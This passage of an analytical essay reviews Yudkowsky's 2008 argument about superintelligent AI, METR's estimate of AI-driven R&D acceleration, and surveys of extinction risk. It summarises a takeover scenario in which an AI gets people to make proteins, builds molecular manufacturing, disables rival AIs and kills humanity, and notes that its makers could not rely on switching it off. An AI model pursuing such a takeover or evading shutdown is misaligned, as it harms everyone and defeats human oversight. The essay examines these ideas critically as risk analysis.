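The best evidence on that question is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that METR had ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

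The estimate is rough. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method of analysis, and 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. Outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The benchmarks also consist of tasks with clear answers, and progress on less well-defined work may have been slower.

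Even so, the finding supports an important part of Yudkowsky's argument. In 2008 he could only imagine AI speeding up AI research, and now it is happening. But a doubling does not show that the process has passed the threshold. Suppose each improvement people make leads to half an improvement by AI, which leads to a quarter, and so on. The total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, so progress doubles even though k is only 0.5. It then levels off, as the neutron count did every time Fermi's team moved the rod except the last. A process on its way to an explosion could also pass through a doubling, so we can't tell from the figure alone whether progress will level off or explode.

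It is also very far from a jump within weeks. At double speed, four weeks bring eight weeks of progress at the old rate. Fitting ten years of progress into four weeks would take a speed-up of about 130 times. People also still do essential work. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it might do so soon.

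Whether the speed-up will reinforce itself depends partly on computing power, which researchers need to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied four leading laboratories from 2014 to 2024. One of their models suggested that extra research labour could make up for scarce computing power, but another, which accounted for the growing size of the experiments, suggested that it could not.

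METR's finding somewhat supports the first answer. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, noted that research labour had grown faster while computing power had not, yet progress had still roughly doubled. That counts against the view that a shortage of computing power would cancel most of the benefit, though the shortage could still become serious later. Davidson thought an intelligence explosion had become more likely but said it could still go either way. Two METR researchers had reached a similar position in a July note on the economics of the subject (METR, 2026). They listed several ways an acceleration might fizzle out, including a lack of data, but could not rule out a long and rapid one.

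### From protein folding to molecular manufacturing

A fast mind is a threat only if it can also act quickly. Yudkowsky calculates that a brain could physically run a million times as fast as a human one. At that speed, it would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds and about 19,000 years' thinking in a week. Ordinary machinery would seem very slow to such a mind, so it would look for the quickest way to get faster machinery.

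In his scenario, the AI learns to design proteins for particular jobs and gets people to make them. The proteins form a crude molecular machine, which the AI uses to build better ones until it has molecular manufacturing, the technology discussed in the book's nanotechnology chapter. This might take about a week after the AI solves protein folding. The AI could then rearrange matter on a huge scale. It could kill people without hating them, because their atoms would be useful for something else. Yudkowsky said this was only a scenario he had thought of and warned that each added detail makes a story less probable.

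AI has since completed much of the first step. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could, and other programs have since designed new proteins that work. In 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, a pioneer of protein design. Molecular manufacturing did not follow within a week or within the next six years.

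AlphaFold shows that protein folding was less of a turning point than Yudkowsky suggested, though it does not refute his whole scenario, since it is a specialised program and he was imagining a superintelligence. The later steps would need most of the ingenuity, and the chapter gives little reason to think they could be done in days. The leader in protein folding also did not gain the power to stop its rivals, and Baker's group published a competing program within a year.

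### Why the first AI would have to be Friendly

Yudkowsky sorts plans for reducing the risk by how many people must cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even one small group defects, and he considers such strategies unworkable. A majoritarian strategy needs the support of most voters or most countries, and may take decades of political work. A local strategy needs only enough talent and money in one place for a specific task. He usually prefers local strategies, because raising 100 million dollars is hard but much easier than changing world politics.

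The kind of strategy that could work depends on what AI can do. If the first powerful AI could not cause a catastrophe by itself, and a majority of well-designed AIs could restrain the rest, a majoritarian strategy might be enough. For instance, governments could require researchers to report their safety methods and penalise those whose AIs did harm.

Yudkowsky expected a first-mover effect instead, in which the outcome would depend mainly on the first mind to pass some threshold of intelligence. This requires that the first such AI could wipe out humanity if its goals were bad, and could protect humanity from later AIs if its goals were good. The threshold might be the point where self-improvement sustains itself, but a lead of hours might also be enough if the winner could disable its rivals or take over the internet's computers first. His precedent is humans, who developed technology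 slightly earlier than their close relatives, the chimpanzees, and took control of the planet.

If Yudkowsky is right, someone must build a Friendly AI at the first attempt and before anyone builds a worse one. Its makers could not rely on being able to switch it off or correct it later. He thought it sensible to prepare for this case even though it might never arise, because a bridge built for trucks will also carry cars. If AI turned out to grow slowly, people could switch to a majoritarian strategy and still benefit from the technical work.

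This argument underestimates the drawbacks of preparing for a sudden jump. A careful team also has to finish first, even though its care will slow it down. And researchers who prepare only for a sudden jump may neglect methods that work well when there is time to find and correct mistakes.

### A changed view on computing power

Yudkowsky believed in 2008 that more computing power made the problem worse, because it helped people build AI by brute force, without understanding it, and did nothing to make the AI Friendly. He still did not advocate restricting the use of supercomputers in AI research. He doubted the benefit and expected the whole field to fight the idea, although he would not have put much effort into opposing it himself. Laptops would soon be as powerful as existing supercomputers, and AI had no equivalent of the large, visible plants that enrich uranium.

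In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for much stronger measures than those he had earlier declined to support. They want an international agreement to stop the development of more powerful AI, with advanced chips kept where inspectors can monitor them. They suggest limiting anyone outside the monitoring system to a number of chips as low as eight of the best from 2024. They would also ban research into more efficient methods of building AI, which addresses his earlier point about the laptop. If nothing else worked, they would have governments destroy an illegal data centre by force.

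The change makes sense given how AI developed. The most capable systems now depend on huge data centres full of specialised chips that only a few companies can make, so AI now has large, visible plants. Yudkowsky had also lost hope that a small group would solve the technical problem in time. But he still believes that a single superintelligence could kill everyone, so the plan needs almost every capable country to take part or submit. In 2008 he would have called that a unanimous strategy, and he relies on the threat of force to make it workable.

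## The 2008 survey and what its estimates are worth

Yudkowsky's argument gives reasons to fear superintelligent AI but no probability that it will kill everyone. Participants at the conference that launched the book estimated that probability in an informal survey, and *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the results. The conference took place at Oxford's Saïd Business School from 17 to 20 July 2008, and many of the book's contributors spoke there.

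Respondents gave their best guesses about eight kinds of disaster before 2100. For each kind, they estimated the chance that it would kill at least a million people, at least a billion people, or everyone. They also estimated the overall risk of extinction. The median answers were:

| Disaster before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
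| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| All causes | – | – | 19% |

### Who answered

The survey report plots the individual answers as dots, but its text gives neither the number of respondents nor the response rate. Bostrom later described the respondents as mainly academic experts and cautioned that they did not necessarily represent the wider expert community. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes probably worry about them more than their colleagues do.

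Some respondents may also have answered after hearing alarming lectures. According to the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008), the arms-control specialist Joseph Cirincione planned to describe how Russian officers mistook a Norwegian weather rocket for an American attack in 1995. But James Hughes listed over-pessimism and fatalism among the biases that go with apocalyptic thinking, and Steve Rayner compared modern predictions of catastrophe with religious prophecy.

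Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, although they recognised that some might have meant zero. Leaving them out could have raised the medians. Suppose five of nine people answer a question with 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%, and the other four leave it blank because they think the disaster is impossible. The median of the five answers is 5%, but if the blanks count as zeros, the median of all nine is 1%. The effect would be largest for hazards that many people dismissed, which in 2008 probably included AI and nanotechnology.

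### Do the estimates fit together?

If the hazards were independent, the chance of escaping all of them would be the product of the chances of escaping each one. Nuclear war can be left out of this calculation because the line for all wars already covers it. The other seven medians give a combined extinction risk of

1 − (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.995 × 0.9995 × 0.9997) ≈ 15.6%.

The median for all causes was 19%, so the hazards missing from the list would have to carry a combined risk of about 4%. Respondents suggested several missing hazards, including a totalitarian world government, climate disasters, asteroid impacts and physics experiments. Some simply wrote that there were other risks, known or unknowable.

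The two totals are fairly close, but this doesn't show that the respondents were consistent, because medians need not combine in the way one person's probabilities do. If three people each give a 30% chance to a different hazard and zero to the other two, the median for every hazard is zero, but all three people put the total risk at 30%. Combining medians can also overstate the total. Suppose one person gives 10% to each of two hazards, a second gives 10% only to the first, and a third gives 10% only to the second. Both medians are 10%, which combine to 19%, but the median total is only 10%.

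The hazards also overlap. A nanotechnology weapon or an engineered virus used in a war would fall under two lines of the table, so the 15.6% may include some disasters twice.

A second calculation divides the median for extinction by the median for a billion deaths, which gives a rough idea of how likely respondents thought a disaster of that size would be to kill everyone. The result is 1 in 100 for a natural pandemic (0.05/5), 1 in 5 for an engineered one (2/10) and 1 in 1 for AI (5/5). This fits a remark by Bostrom and Ćirković that, with superintelligence as Yudkowsky imagined it, people may be either completely safe or doomed, with little chance of anything in between.

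But the respondents also thought AI could cause a disaster short of extinction. They put the chance of AI killing at least a million people at 10%, twice their figure for extinction. If smaller AI disasters are possible, people might learn from one before a larger one happens.

### What events have settled

Two of the kinds of disaster in the survey have already killed more than a million people. Respondents considered a million deaths from war almost certain, and wars in Syria, Ethiopia, Ukraine, Sudan and elsewhere have together killed well over that number since 2008. COVID-19 has killed about seven million people by official counts, and far more by estimates of excess deaths. If the virus spread naturally from animals, it counts as a natural pandemic, and respondents had given a 60% chance that one would kill a million people. If researchers engineered it, it counts as an engineered pandemic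 instead. It is unclear which category would include an unaltered virus that escaped from a laboratory.

The survey's natural pandemic category was ambiguous even in 2008. The book's introduction puts deaths from HIV/AIDS at 2.9 million a year, a rate that would kill another million people in about four months. Anyone who counted HIV/AIDS should have answered close to 100%. The median of 60% suggests that most respondents were thinking of a new disease, but the label did not specify one. Bostrom and Ćirković had advised researchers to define risks clearly before asking for probabilities. The survey mostly did this by fixing death tolls and a date, but its labels should have been more precise.

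Neither result is much evidence for or against the extinction estimates. If the 19% risk were spread evenly over the years to 2100, humanity would have had about a 96% chance of surviving until late 2026. With zero risk the chance would have been 100%, so survival so far is only slight evidence against the estimate.

### The book's warnings about judgement

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that readers should take the results "with a grain of salt" because of several likely biases. Yudkowsky had described some of them in Bostrom and Ćirković's book, in a chapter that surveys psychological research on how people misjudge risks.

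One bias that could have affected the estimates is availability, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In a 1978 study, people thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease, although disease killed about 16 times as many. A follow-up found that such errors closely matched newspaper coverage. A conference full of disaster scenarios could therefore have raised the estimates. But availability can also lower them, because nobody remembers a human extinction. People who live on flood plains, for example, tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst possible.

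Added details can also make a story seem more likely when they should make it seem less likely, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations in 1983. They asked a second group about the same break together with a Russian invasion of Poland. The second group gave higher probabilities, although both events together cannot be more likely than either one alone. The same error may have inflated the nanotechnology estimate. For nanotechnology weapons to cause extinction, someone must develop the technology, turn it into weapons and use them, and every defence must fail. Yet respondents gave this scenario the joint highest extinction risk on the list.

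The overall estimate could instead be too low, because any one of many causes could lead to extinction, and people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several things will happen. For example, if seven independent events each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9^7, or about 52%. Nobody knows how far these errors cancelled out.

*Global Catastrophic Risks* also warns about overconfidence. Survey respondents were asked for single best guesses, so someone who had studied a hazard for years could give the same number as someone who had never thought about it. Asking for a range would have helped to tell them apart.

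### Better ways to ask

Researchers later debated how to estimate such risks. Tonn and Stiefel (2013), in *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks*, concluded that no published estimate of extinction risk used a suitably rigorous method. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, collected 67 claims about the likelihood of existential hazards. They found that 45% of their sources relied at least partly on subjective opinion, including every source on AI.

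Beard and colleagues rated opinion surveys medium for rigour, but low for usefulness and handling of uncertainty. Averaging many opinions can cancel out individual errors, but only if each person judges independently and has some information about the answer. Beard and colleagues doubted that people at a conference could judge independently. They preferred structured methods such as the Delphi technique, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of each other's answers and reasons, then answer again.

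More formal methods are not always better. Beard and colleagues report that two groups of researchers used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory research on influenza, and got answers that differed by a factor of more than ten million. The best forecasters of extinction are also hard to identify, because nobody can have a record of predicting it correctly.

Seth Baum, who had criticised the book for neglecting expert elicitation, replied to Beard and colleagues. He separated the probability of an existential catastrophe into two parts:

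P(catastrophe) = P(initial event) × P(sufficient harm, given the event).

Estimating the chance of an initial catastrophe takes different evidence from estimating the chance that it leads to extinction. An epidemiologist may know how easily an engineered virus could spread, but whether the survivors could rebuild depends on farming, government and much else. The survey's respondents had to combine both judgments in one number. Their median estimates for an engineered pandemic were 10% for a billion deaths and 2% for extinction. This implies a 20% chance of extinction if a billion people die, but nobody asked the respondents for that figure or their reasons for it.

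Baum also argued that better estimates generally take more work, and that decision-makers only sometimes need a probability. Beard and colleagues largely agreed, but thought researchers could make their estimates more rigorous without much extra effort. For instance, respondents in 2008 could have written down their reasons.

### Later surveys

The largest later surveys of extinction risk from AI come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe surveys from 2022 and 2023 in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. For the 2023 survey, they wrote to everyone they could reach who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 people took part. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included specialists and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events).

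Two surveys from 2026 drew on much more concerned groups. One covered 59 people invited to a summit on existential risk, a group fairly similar to the 2008 respondents. The other, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), covered the audience at a Harvard event.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Extinction through superintelligent AI by 2100 | 5% |
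| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction through AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | Extinction through AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Existential-risk experts in the same tournament | Extinction through AI by 2100 | 4.75% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment through AI, at any time | 5% |
| Summit participants, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% |
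| Harvard audience, before the event | Almost the same question as the AI researchers | 40–60% |

The choice of sample matters. The Harvard audience's median estimate was about ten times the AI researchers', probably in large part because people worried about AI were more likely to attend. The summit's 25% includes disempowerment as well as extinction, so it also covers more than the 2008 survey's 19%. One respondent put extinction alone below 10%.

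Selection bias is a smaller problem for the AI Impacts surveys. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that 15% of the people contacted in 2023 took part, but the invitation did not mention risk and few people dropped out once they had started. The median was still 5% among those who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. A worried minority is therefore unlikely to have produced the result. But people gave much the same answer whether or not they had studied the question, so the 5% may not reflect much expertise.

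The wording of a question also affects the estimates. AI Impacts asked another randomly chosen group about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans failing to control AI. This cannot be more probable than AI causing that outcome in any way, which was the general question. But the median was 10% instead of 5%, much as the book's account of the conjunction fallacy would predict. Researchers also expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but not to be able to do every job until 2116. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap of about 70 years between two such similar milestones.

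A good record on short-term questions does not settle whom to believe, because two groups that predicted some things well disagreed greatly about the danger from AI. Superforecasters have such a record, but according to Beard and colleagues their advantage shrinks considerably on questions more than a year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes another group whose median forecasts on AI research benchmarks were mostly accurate. Three-quarters of that group gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

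In late 2025, 272 experts took part in the kind of structured exercise that Beard and colleagues had recommended for AI, a three-round Delphi study run by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if current practices continued, including a 21.5% chance for AI with dangerous capabilities.

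The Delphi study set a much lower threshold than the 2008 survey, which is partly why its results sound far more alarming. It counted more than a million deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage as a catastrophe, and Hurricane Katrina alone exceeded the damage figure. Bostrom and Ćirković's example of a global catastrophe was 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage. The experts gave each of the other six risks more than a 5% chance. If all 24 risks were independent, the minimum figures of 10% and 5% would make at least one catastrophe within five years about 89% likely, and the experts' actual estimates would imply a higher chance. But the risks overlap, and dividing a danger into many parts can make people overestimate the total, the "unpacking bias" that Sandberg and Bostrom had mentioned. The Delphi study also did not ask about extinction, so it cannot replace the 2008 estimates.

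Estimates from individuals are even harder to compare. Klainerman (2026) cites two in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a time period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there were no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

### Why matching numbers prove little

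The conference participants in 2008 and the AI researchers in 2023 both gave a median of 5%, but the second figure does not confirm the first. The participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100, while the researchers estimated the risk of extinction or disempowerment, with no deadline. Taken literally, the researchers' figure would imply a lower risk of extinction by 2100 than the participants' figure.

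Both groups were judging an event that has never happened, and many of their members knew the same arguments. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if each group had measured the risk in a different way, as geologists and astronomers can for asteroid impacts. Both groups may also have chosen 5% simply to say that a disaster was unlikely but possible. AI Impacts asked a related question in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and the median chance given for an extremely bad outcome was 5% each time. The median stayed the same between the last two surveys even though the date by which researchers expected AI to outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier.

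Asking AI systems does not solve the problem. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers the researchers' question. The models learned from much of the same human writing, so their answers are far from 241 independent judgements.
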